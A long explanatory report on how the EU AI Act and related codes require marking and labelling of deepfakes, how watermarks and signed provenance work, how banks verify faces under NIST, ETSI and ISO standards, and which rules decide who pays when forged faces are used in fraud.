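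If an American company uses an image generator to put a celebrity in an advert shown in the EU, the generator's provider has to mark the file and the company has to label the advert. Providers of free and open-source systems have the same duties. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the picture.

The AI Act does not require deployers to label deepfakes when they act in a purely personal capacity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this exempts a private person who posts deepfakes on social media. The exemption ends when someone regularly makes money from the activity. Under a literal reading, a habitual fraudster is therefore a deployer and breaks the Act with every unlabelled deepfake, but a fine adds little to a prison sentence for fraud.

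Police and other authorities need not label a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The duty is lighter for works whose artistic, satirical or fictional nature is obvious to their audience. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor must still disclose the de-aging, but can do so in the credits. A work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative, so a documentary that replaces a witness's face would probably need an ordinary label. The Flemish party's video of Donald Trump probably would too, since some commenters thought it was real.

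Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The ban on nudifier apps took effect that same day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A face-swapping start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with €100 billion risks up to €3 billion. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The marking duty is too new to have an enforcement record.

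### Does an invented face count?

The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. An invented face belongs to no real person, so on a plain reading the definition might not cover it.

The European Commission reads the definition more broadly, so that the person shown need only resemble someone who "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". That covers a realistic AI-generated persona but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. According to the law firm Reed Smith, technology companies had hoped for a narrower reading.

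The broad reading suits the purpose of the rule, because a viewer can't tell that a realistic face doesn't belong to a real person. But under that reading, the word "existing" excludes little beyond things that couldn't exist, such as dragons, and a company facing a fine could fairly argue that the text should have been clearer. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

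Providers have to mark synthetic images whether or not they meet the legal definition of a deepfake, so an invented portrait from a compliant generator carries a hidden mark either way. Only the visible label depends on that definition. A selfie sent to a bank may not need a label even if it is a deepfake, because the deployer's duty is to inform the people exposed to it, and if only software examines the selfie, there may be nobody to inform.

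### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but does not specify how to make them. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code written by independent experts, fills in the detail, with one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission announced it on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

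Providers who sign must normally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and an invisible watermark in the content itself. They must also offer a tool, generally free, that checks for their marks. Small providers may charge for very heavy use, but they can never charge the police, journalists, researchers and certain other groups, which don't include banks. Naming the AI system in the metadata, or describing what it changed, is optional.

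Deployers who sign must put a label containing the letters "AI" on a deepfake where people will notice it, such as the top right corner. In a video, the label should reappear at intervals where possible, in case someone joins late or shares a clip. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start. The EU supplies three free icons: "AI" alone, "AI generated" and "AI modified". Tests in several member states found that people noticed and understood the two icons with an added word better. The tests covered whether people recognised and trusted the label, but not whether it keeps anyone from losing money.

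Signing the code makes compliance easier to show but doesn't prove it. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory follows the code, and may count doing so in its favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information. Companies can sign either section alone but can't choose individual commitments, according to the European Commission.

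According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, 103 of them as providers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. The deployers include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. PPC Land reports that Meta had refused to sign the EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models.

Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI, the developer of Grok, are not on the list. Their products may still carry marks, and the law applies to them anyway. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies Google works with to promote trust in content across platforms.

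### How signed provenance data works

The code doesn't name a standard for signed metadata, but the news industry's standards body, IPTC, considers C2PA the only technology that meets its description. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, works in four steps:

1. The software that makes or edits a picture writes a record of what it did, for example that a generative model created the picture.
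2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate stating whose key it is.
4. Anyone checking the file recalculates the hash, uses the matching public key to test the signature, and looks up whether a trusted body issued the certificate.

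If all of this succeeds, the checker knows that the key's owner signed this record for this exact picture, but the record can still be false. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one to sign a picture it hadn't taken. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a screen that shows a forged face.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many apps drop attached data when they compress a picture. The code normally requires signatories to keep their signing keys secret, but it makes an exception for software that runs on the user's own computer and can't store a key safely. A forger who extracts such a key could sign false records with it.

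### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture, so a screenshot can preserve it. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks trained together. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other learns to recognise the change, even after cropping or compression.

A much simpler scheme shows why this is possible. The provider keeps a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each of a picture's n pixels. To mark the picture, its software raises the brightness of every +1 pixel by a small amount α and lowers every −1 pixel by the same amount. The detector takes each pixel's difference from its surroundings, xᵢ, multiplies it by the pattern's value there, wᵢ, and adds up the results:

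S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (σ√n)

Here σ is the typical size of the differences between pixels. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses cancel out, so S is around 0, rarely more than 2 or 3 away. In a marked picture, S averages α√n/σ.

For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with σ = 20 and a change of one brightness level out of 255, S is about 50. If the detector reports a mark when S exceeds 5, it wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million, assuming the differences are independent. Compression that erases four-fifths of the pattern still leaves S at about 10. Cropping the picture to a 200-by-200 square around the face has the same effect on S, provided the detector has the square's original position.

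If a watermark detector lines up the pattern even one pixel off, its score falls to about 0. Real systems therefore need training or a search procedure to cope with cropping, rotation and resizing. A forger can also attack the mark deliberately by adding noise to the picture and having a diffusion model rebuild it. The face looks nearly the same, but the model has replaced the fine detail that held the pattern.

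The opposite attack is to add a mark to a genuine picture. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial change to it with an AI editor, and the result will truthfully carry an AI mark. A politician caught on camera could then cite the mark to dismiss the photograph as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

### Whether marks survive reposting

Under the code, marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen, as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also test them against deliberate removal and copying. But the code sets no minimum score, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so a bank choosing between two detection tools has no common figure for comparing them.

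Even a mark that survives helps viewers only if the platform reads it and tells them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried C2PA data, to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see it. That same autumn, an audit by Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that platforms had labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made posts.

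Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, and platforms may do better now. YouTube has since begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). But Article 50 doesn't oblige platforms to label content, because a platform that merely distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission only encourages such platforms to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels, whatever tool the forger used, among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

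Anyone checking a file also needs a separate detector for each provider. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a solution, such as a shared detector or a public marker in the file that identifies the right one. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports that experts warn the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

### Rules in China, India and South Korea

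Three Asian countries brought in labelling rules before the EU's took effect. China and India place more of the burden on platforms.

| Country | In force since | Visible label | Hidden mark | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | On AI content that could mislead the public | Required in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | Must check metadata and label confirmed or suspected AI content |
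| India | February 2026 | On realistic synthetic images, audio and video | Permanent metadata or an identifier, where feasible | Large ones must ask uploaders to declare AI content and check the answer |
| South Korea | January 2026 | On realistic deepfakes that AI companies' services produce | An alternative to a visible label for less realistic content | No general duty under its AI law |

China's rules let a provider supply a file without the visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which would give investigators a lead. India also expects services that create synthetic media to take technical steps against false documents and deceptive impersonation, which is closer to a rule against fraud than anything in Article 50. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly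 $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

### What labels do to belief

People remember labels well just after reading them, as the test with labelled clips of Joe Biden showed, but a video can still influence people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning that it was fake. A label is therefore only a partial remedy for someone depicted in a deepfake.

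Labels can also reduce trust in honest people. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made readers in the United States and Britain rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A charity that labels an honest AI illustration may lose some credibility, which a fraudster can avoid by not labelling a fake.

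A greater worry for fraud is that people may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that readers who saw fact-checkers' warnings on only some false headlines rated the unmarked false ones as slightly more believable than readers who saw no warnings at all. The effect disappeared when true headlines carried a "verified" mark. The study tested written headlines, so the result may not carry over to faces, but the same reasoning applies.

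Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 videos, of which 200 are AI-made, and the makers label 150 of those. Only 50 of the remaining 850 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made has fallen from 20% to about 6%, and the viewer has good reason to trust unlabelled videos more. But no fraudster labelled anything, so unlabelled adverts in which a prime minister recommends an investment are as likely to be fake as before. A viewer who trusts these adverts more because they have no label will be easier to cheat.

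The label tells people that AI made or altered something. The code's drafters don't present it as a guide to trustworthiness, and a labelled advert can still be a swindle. It would help if public campaigns about the new icons also explained that a missing icon doesn't prove content is genuine.

### Would marks have stopped known frauds?

At ABN AMRO, a visible label was always unlikely, and a hidden mark would have helped only if the man had used a tool that adds one and the bank had looked for it. Many forgers can avoid such tools. Article 50 covers complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but the Commission accepts that it doesn't cover open-source components, such as a model that users build into their own software. A competent forger can download such a model and run it at home without adding any mark.

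Other forgers use whatever is convenient, such as browser-based face-swapping apps sold as entertainment. A company offering such an app in the EU now has to mark its output, and an authority that can locate the company can fine it for not doing so.

The fake newscasts of Mark Carney reached people through Facebook adverts. Facebook is the best place to check for marks that identify AI content, because one company sees every advert before the victims do. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) dates Meta's approach to identifying and labelling AI content to February 2024, more than a year before those adverts ran. In the Arup case, the employee saw a prepared video through conferencing software. Signed metadata wouldn't normally survive being shown that way, and a watermark would have helped only if something in the call had checked for it.

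Banks are in a better position because they can check every selfie for a watermark. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 applicants use forged faces, and that 30 of the forgeries come from tools that add a watermark. If 27 of those watermarks survive, and the detector wrongly finds a watermark in one genuine selfie in a million, the bank catches 27 forgers and probably flags nobody else. Nearly all its alerts are then correct, compared with fewer than one in twenty for the ordinary deepfake detector in the earlier example.

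That advantage disappears if honest people's selfies carry marks too. If one honest applicant in 200 submits a picture that a marking AI tool has retouched, the bank gets another 500 alerts, and only about 5% of all its alerts involve a forger. The exemption for standard editing should cover many light retouches, but not every beauty filter. The bank needs to know whether the tool smoothed the skin or replaced the face, but the code makes that information optional. Requiring it for faces would probably reduce fraud more than any change to the icons.

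A selfie without a mark is very weak evidence that an applicant is genuine. In the example, it lowers the chance that the applicant is a forger only from 0.10% to 0.07%, so the bank would be wrong to relax any other check.

Banks also face practical obstacles. In an injection attack, the bank never receives the original file or its signed metadata, so it has to rely on the watermark. Until signatories connect their detectors, the bank would have to query each provider separately, which could mean sending customers' faces to several outside companies. The code requires those companies to delete the pictures immediately after checking them and to supply a signed copy of the result on request. A bank could show that copy to the police or to an applicant who disputes a refusal.

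## What must banks and other identity checkers do?

In most countries, anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify their customers, though banks can choose whether to check selfies for watermarks. A supervisor can fine a bank that identifies customers badly. These laws rarely go into detail about faces. Supervisors' guidance explains how to meet the duty, and technical standards cover how to build and test the software. A standard binds a bank only if a law, a supervisor or a contract requires the bank to follow it.

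A bank that opens an account for someone using a forged face hasn't necessarily broken the law. A supervisor would normally ask whether the bank's procedures suited the risk, and one false customer among thousands is weak evidence that they didn't.

### The legal duty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets a common standard that asks countries to make banks verify customers' identities from reliable, independent documents, data or information. FATF can't punish a bank, but it evaluates countries and puts those with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists, which gives governments a reason to legislate. Under its 2020 guidance on digital identity, banks need not treat customers they never meet as high-risk if the identification system is reliable enough.

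US law lets banks decide much of how they verify customers. A bank must have procedures that give it a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The US Treasury's FinCEN (2024) notes that banks may ask for an unexpired government document with a photograph, but the rule requires neither this nor a selfie. Banks must also keep monitoring accounts after opening them.

The Dutch anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft, requires banks to verify customers' identity at the start and monitor them afterwards. From July 2027, an EU regulation will apply directly in every member state. It will require banks to verify a person's identity either from an identity document, with information from other reliable sources where relevant, or through an electronic identity that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" level of assurance.

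Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied since October 2023, a bank that checks a customer without an employee taking part should make sure that the customer takes the picture during the application, and should test for liveness. EU law requires banks to make every effort to follow such guidelines, but a supervisor can fine a bank only if it has breached the underlying law.

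The Monetary Authority of Singapore lets banks verify customers without a selfie. Under a 2018 circular, a bank may rely on MyInfo, a government store of verified personal details that customers share after logging in with their national digital identity. For other customers it never meets, the bank needs a safeguard against impersonation, such as a live video call or a biometric check. A forged face won't get a criminal past a bank that relies on MyInfo, but taking over someone's government login might.

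### What FinCEN asks banks to report

FinCEN's 2024 alert drew on banks' reports of suspicious activity. Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-made, and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. New York's financial regulator has also issued guidance on AI-enabled fraud, according to Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024).

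Some of FinCEN's warning signs concern the customer's picture. A customer may look much older or younger than their date of birth suggests, or their photograph may match one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Others concern behaviour during the check, such as using third-party webcam software, or blaming technical glitches and asking to switch to another means of communication. The rest appear only after the account is open, such as rapid transactions on a new account or withdrawals straight after deposits.

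FinCEN asks for the keyword "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in reports of such cases. Using the keyword is voluntary, but the law already requires the reports. FinCEN's alert creates no duty to detect forged faces, but a bank that ignored it might find it harder to convince a supervisor that its procedures were reasonable.

### The American and European technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes much further. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) set requirements for services that prove people's identities to federal agencies. Anyone else may follow them voluntarily. This revision replaces one from 2017 and adds controls on injected and forged media.

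A service that checks identities remotely must:

- use technical controls that make it more likely that the images come from a real camera, for example by detecting a virtual camera or a tampered phone;
- analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery;
- test the analysis software on forged and genuine media, and tell the organisations that rely on it, if they ask, how many forgeries it missed.

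The guidelines also recommend, but don't require, that people review the software's decisions. If an employee checks the applicant over video, the service must include unpredictable requests, such as to move an object between the camera and the face.

Temoshok and colleagues set limits for several other errors but don't cap the share of forgeries that the analysis software may miss. A service whose software missed most forgeries could apparently still meet the testing requirement if it ran the tests and disclosed the result.

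Face-matching software must wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 pairs of different people and wrongly reject no more than one in 100 genuine pairs. The invented software in the earlier threshold example couldn't meet both limits, because it reached the required false match rate only at a threshold that rejected 8% of honest applicants. Better software could meet both limits and still accept a blended face.

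A simpler NIST requirement is that the service notify the person at a validated postal address or phone number and explain how to dispute the check, though an email is enough at the lowest of the three assurance levels. If ABN AMRO had sent letters to the independently confirmed addresses of the Dutch tenants whose documents ended up there, some of them could have learned about the accounts within days.

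The European standards body ETSI (2025) has a detailed standard for proving identity, but it applies to trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures, and not to banks as such. An applicant who uses a physical document remotely must show it to the camera live, because ETSI does not accept still photographs or earlier recordings. The service must check at least three security features, two of which have to change with the viewing angle, as holograms do. It must also protect the process against injected video and detect generated or altered documents.

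Under ETSI's rules, the man at ABN AMRO would have needed a convincing video of each passport as well as a doctored selfie. According to LSTI's *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, companies seeking certification must also show auditors test results for presentation and injection attacks, and the certification runs on a two-year cycle.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it adds on forged faces |
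|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule | US banks | No specific check |
| FinCEN alert | Nobody, beyond the existing duty to report | Warning signs and a keyword |
| NIST guidelines | Services working for US federal agencies | Controls on injected and forged media, with no maximum miss rate |
| European Banking Authority guidelines | EU banks, which must make every effort to comply | A picture taken during the application, and a liveness test |
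| ETSI standard | Trust services that adopt it or that a law or contract holds to it | Live video of the document and protection against injection |

### What a liveness certificate proves

Banks usually buy liveness software, and suppliers advertise that it has passed a test under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), sets out how to test resistance to presentation attacks at the camera and excludes attacks anywhere else in the system.

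A letter from iBeta (2025), an American testing laboratory, reports that a face-checking device from Iris ID passed its test. In July 2025 iBeta's testers tried to fool the device 900 times and failed every time. For each type of fake, they planned 150 attacks and 50 attempts by real people, and stopped after eight hours if they hadn't finished. This was a Level 1 test, which uses only simple methods. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) limits materials to $30 for each type of fake, and gives photographs, paper masks and short videos on a screen as typical examples.

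Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all n attempts fail falls to 5% when the success rate per attempt, p, is about 3/n. The 900 attempts cover six types of fake, and one type may work better than another, so it is fairer to set n at 150, the number of attempts per type. The result is then compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% for any one type. At 2% per attempt, a criminal who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting in at least once. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the testers reused a limited number of fakes made from only a few people's faces, so their attempts were not independent.

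An average score can also be misleading. ISO compares two products, each tested against ten types of fake. One stops nine types completely but never stops the tenth, so it scores 90%. The other stops 85% of the fakes of every type. Once criminals discover the tenth type, they can get past the higher-scoring product every time, which makes it the worse of the two.

ISO sets no pass mark and warns that another laboratory may get different results, so iBeta tells suppliers that they may not call a product "ISO certified". To pass iBeta's Level 1, a product must stop every attack, while at Level 2 up to 1% of attacks may succeed. Level 2 testers make 750 attempts, using materials such as silicone and latex masks that cost up to $300 per type. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that the laboratory launched a harder Level 3 in 2025, starting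 with faces.

The Iris ID result applies to one device running one version of the software. A bank's customers use hundreds of different phones, so a similar letter for a phone app would cover few of them. A device that rejected everybody would also stop all 900 attacks, so the rate at which the device rejects real people matters too. iBeta measured that rate but gave it only in the full report.

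This test does not cover a blended selfie that reaches the bank without a fake in front of the camera. ISO (2025) has published a separate method for testing resistance to face morphs. A bank worried about another ABN AMRO case would need to ask for results from both that test and an injection test.

### Testing injection attacks

Standards for injection attacks are much newer. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, included these attacks in a certification scheme in 2021, according to Carta's *Injection attack* (2025). The standards body CEN (2024) published the first European specification for testing defences against them in November 2024, and iBeta began to offer tests under it in June 2026. ISO is developing an international version, which is planned for publication in 2027 according to a sponsored post on Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS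 18099* (2026).

ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a 2024 draft based on the CEN text, describes three levels. At the "basic" level, a developer may simply declare that the product conforms. For "substantial", a laboratory must try at least ten types of forged or stolen media and two ways of injecting them, and spend 25 person-days on the evaluation. For "high", the minimum is 15 types, three ways and 30 person-days.

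The laboratory's testers count an attack as a vulnerability if it works once and they can repeat it, rather than calculating a success rate from hundreds of attempts. They then score how hard the attack was, using factors such as the time, expertise and inside knowledge it took. An attack that scores above the level the product is being tested for doesn't count against it, so a product can pass at "substantial" even though the testers broke into it.

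That is a reasonable way to test, since no product resists every attacker. But a pass means less as tools improve, because an attack that needed an expert last year may need only downloaded software this year. Under the draft, an attack's level can change, so a bank should ask for the date of the test as well as the level.

The draft also has the laboratory check how often the product rejects genuine users, and gives 15% as an example of a rate too high to pass. A bank would probably find even 10% unacceptable. Carta, who edited the CEN specification and runs a testing laboratory, writes that no system is invulnerable.

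### Do supervisors punish banks for accepting forged faces?

In July 2026 De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for failing to monitor some of its existing high-risk customers properly (DNB, 2026). The fine did not concern the accounts opened with doctored selfies in 2025. The decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank* (2026), covers September 2023 to September 2024, before those accounts were opened, and DNB applied the provision on continuous monitoring, not the one on verifying identity.

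The fine still matters for forged faces, because monitoring is the bank's chance to catch a false customer who passed the selfie check. In one of DNB's examples, a customer received about €300,000 from his own company and withdrew it in cash before the bank began to investigate, which took more than two months from the start of the pattern. During the investigation he received nearly €200,000 more and withdrew almost all of it. The withdrawals continued for at least three weeks after the bank had judged the risk unacceptable. Nobody suggests that this man used a forged face, but FinCEN lists withdrawals straight after deposits as a warning sign, and a forger at a bank this slow would have just as much time to take money out.

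DNB reduced the fine from €10 million because ABN AMRO accepted the findings. The final amount was about 0.1% of the bank's 2025 revenue of €8.7 billion.

It is hard to tell from published decisions whether any institution has been penalised specifically for accepting a forged face. Supervisors punish weak procedures, so a forged selfie might appear only as one customer file in a case about poor identity checks. To fine a bank over forged faces, a supervisor would probably have to show that the bank kept using a check it should have known was inadequate. One man opening 47 accounts in a year would be useful evidence, but DNB would still have to compare the bank's controls with what was reasonable in 2025, before most laboratories offered injection tests.

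### The cost of stricter checks

Many of the errors that standards allow are rejections of honest applicants. Under the NIST guidelines, document-checking software may wrongly reject up to 10% of genuine documents and wrongly accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply to a service that only just meets the limits. The document check rejects 1,000 of them, and the face match rejects 1% of the remaining 9,000, or 90 people. If nobody tries again, 1,090 people fail, not counting any errors in the liveness check and forgery analysis.

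The guidelines also allow a demographic group's error rates to be up to 25% worse than those of the overall population. If the overall false rejection rate is 1%, one group's rate can be as high as 1.25%. Researchers have found far larger gaps in deepfake detectors, but this limit covers biometric matching, and NIST sets no similar limit for software that looks for forged media.

Stricter checks also mean that more companies hold pictures of people's faces. A stolen face can't be replaced like a stolen password, and a collection of selfies paired with passport scans gives an impersonator what they need. NIST requires explicit consent, a published retention period and a documented way to delete biometric data. Romero-Moreno wants the law to go further and require "zero-retention" biometrics, and attributes that standard to NIST, but NIST's general rules on biometrics let services keep the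 data for a stated period.

Deleting everything immediately would protect customers if a bank were breached, but it would also destroy evidence. FinCEN reports that banks often discover AI-made documents when they re-examine a customer's application, and a bank can't search dozens of deleted selfies for one man's features. Keeping selfies for the first few months, when fraudsters are likely to use an account, seems a better compromise than keeping them for years. EU banks also have to keep copies of customers' identification documents for five years after the relationship ends, so they can't delete everything immediately.

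Some people can't take a remote test, for example because they have no suitable phone, no current passport or a disability that prevents them from following the instructions. Temoshok and colleagues recommend "trusted referees" (trained staff who can consider other evidence and decide individual cases) and people who know the applicant and can vouch for them. Most of this is only recommended, so a bank under pressure to cut costs may skip it.

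### Alternatives to the selfie

Meeting the customer at a branch prevents injection, because the applicant never controls the camera. NIST's highest assurance level requires an on-site check for similar reasons. But branches are expensive, and people in rural areas may live hours from one. Staff can also mistake one stranger for another, or accept a morphed passport photo from an accomplice.

Reading the passport chip would have stopped the ABN AMRO man more easily, since he had only copies of the documents. ETSI requires the service to check the issuing state's digital signature and to guard against copied chip data. It warns that copying is difficult to guard against when chips don't support clone detection, and that some countries restrict access to the chips in their national identity cards. A thief who has the real passport could still try a blended selfie.

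At its lowest assurance level, NIST lets services verify people without comparing faces. The applicant can return a code sent to a confirmed address, or report the amount of a small payment made to an account already in their name. These methods work for people without a good camera, but a thief who intercepts the post or controls the account can defeat them.

The EU's digital identity wallet could replace many separate selfie checks. The state or its contractor verifies a person once, and the person then shares signed details with a bank from their phone. Each member state must offer a wallet by the end of December 2026, and banks required to use strong authentication will have to accept it a year later. Customers may choose whether to use it.

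A criminal who gets a wallet in someone else's name would have a credential that every bank trusts, so a mistake at enrolment could do more damage than a single false account. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, therefore say that any video enrolment system must detect both presentation and injection attacks. A country could avoid most of that risk by enrolling people only in person, but people who can't easily travel would then find the wallet hardest to get.

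## Who pays when a forged face is used to steal money?

Even a bank that tests every selfie will sometimes open an account for a forger, and some customers will believe a forged face and send money to such an account. Whoever the forgery fooled usually bears the loss. That is the bank when a criminal uses a customer's face to get past its checks, and the customer when the criminal uses somebody else's face to deceive them. The United Kingdom is the main exception.

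### Why approving the payment matters so much

A payment is unauthorised if somebody makes it without the customer's agreement, for example after using a forged selfie to pass a face check and activate the customer's banking app on another phone. It is authorised if the customer approves it, even if they do so because of a lie.

EU law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless they suspect the customer of fraud. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) describes a woman in Poland who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. In October 2026 the court ruled that her bank had to refund her at once, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank may then try to recover the money, but it has to prove the negligence.

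The usual justification for treating payments a customer was tricked into making differently from payments the customer never authorized is that a bank has to follow its customers' instructions. If it pays without an instruction, it has made a mistake and still owes the customer the full balance, but if the customer gave the instruction, the bank did its job. The fraudster's lie may entitle the customer to cancel the bargain with the fraudster, but the bank took no part in the lie. Banks also control the passwords and face checks that keep strangers out of an account, but they can't watch their customers' video calls. And a customer who regrets a purchase, or who is working with the recipient, could tell the same story as a genuine victim.

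These arguments are reasonable for the bank that sends the money but much weaker for the bank that receives it, which chose to accept the account holder and can see money leaving a new account as fast as it arrives.

### A payment of 60,000 under five sets of rules

Suppose a scammer video calls a woman, using a forged version of her son's face and voice, and says he needs the deposit for a house today. She uses her banking app to send 60,000 in her local currency to an account at another bank in the same country, and by the next day the money is gone.

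In Britain, she would probably get nearly all of it back. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund authorised payment fraud up to £85,000 a claim, under terms described in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator. Her bank may deduct up to £100, so she would receive at least £59,900. The bank that received the money covers half of this, so each bank loses £29,950. She has to take notice of relevant warnings, report the fraud promptly and within 13 months, answer the bank's questions and, if necessary, agree to a police report. But according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, customers lose the refund only if they are grossly negligent.

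The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that the reimbursement cap was going to be £415,000 until the industry objected. Frontier Economics found that the lower cap still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. The exclusions matter more than the cap when fraud involves forged faces. The rules don't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, where many investment scams send their victims. They protect only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so a company like Arup would bear its own loss.

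The EU is about to change its rules, but the change won't help this woman. Under the European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), a bank must refund a deceived consumer in full, with no cap, if the fraudster posed as the consumer's own bank and used "communication channels attributed to" that bank. The consumer must also tell the bank and the police, and must not have been grossly negligent. The rule doesn't cover a fraudster who poses as the victim's son, and it might not cover one who poses as a bank manager on a video call from an unknown WhatsApp number.

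She would also have grounds for a refund if a bank had failed in its duties. Her bank has to suspend a payment it has good reason to think is fraudulent, and both banks have to monitor payments for fraud and be able to prove they did. If they don't, she bears no loss. But under the text, an unusual payment isn't in itself a good reason for suspicion, so a bank could let 60,000 go to a new recipient without breaking the rule.

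None of this is law yet. EU governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December (Jornal Económico, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas*, 2026), and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they can't help anyone before about autumn 2028.

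The new text also weakens the rule the Court of Justice has just confirmed. A bank that reasonably suspects gross negligence behind an unauthorised payment will be able to withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and then refuse it.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, has no cap but covers only phishing, in which a victim enters login details on a fake website or app and the fraudster then makes the payment. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as imposing a 12-hour delay after somebody activates a new digital security token. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company failed in its own, the telecoms company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover the woman's loss because she approved the payment herself.

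Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires designated businesses to take reasonable steps against scams but doesn't promise a refund. Lim explains that the bill provided for mandatory codes for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, and for one outside body to handle complaints against all of them. The woman could claim if one of these businesses had breached its duties and the breach had contributed to her loss. The complaints body can usually award up to several hundred thousand dollars, so the limit is unlikely to matter. She would have difficulty proving the breach, since most of the evidence is in the companies' own records.

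In the United States, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card or password normally bears no more than $50 of an unauthorised electronic payment. The law doesn't require a bank to refund a payment that a customer was tricked into making. Separate commercial law covers most bank wires, which are the most likely way to send $60,000. In June 2026 a House committee approved bills that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026).

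| Rules | Cap on the refund | Main condition | Who bears the woman's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £85,000 | Eligible domestic payment and no gross negligence | The two banks, half each, except for up to £100 |
| EU (planned) | None | The fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, or a bank failed in its fraud checks | The woman, unless a bank failed |
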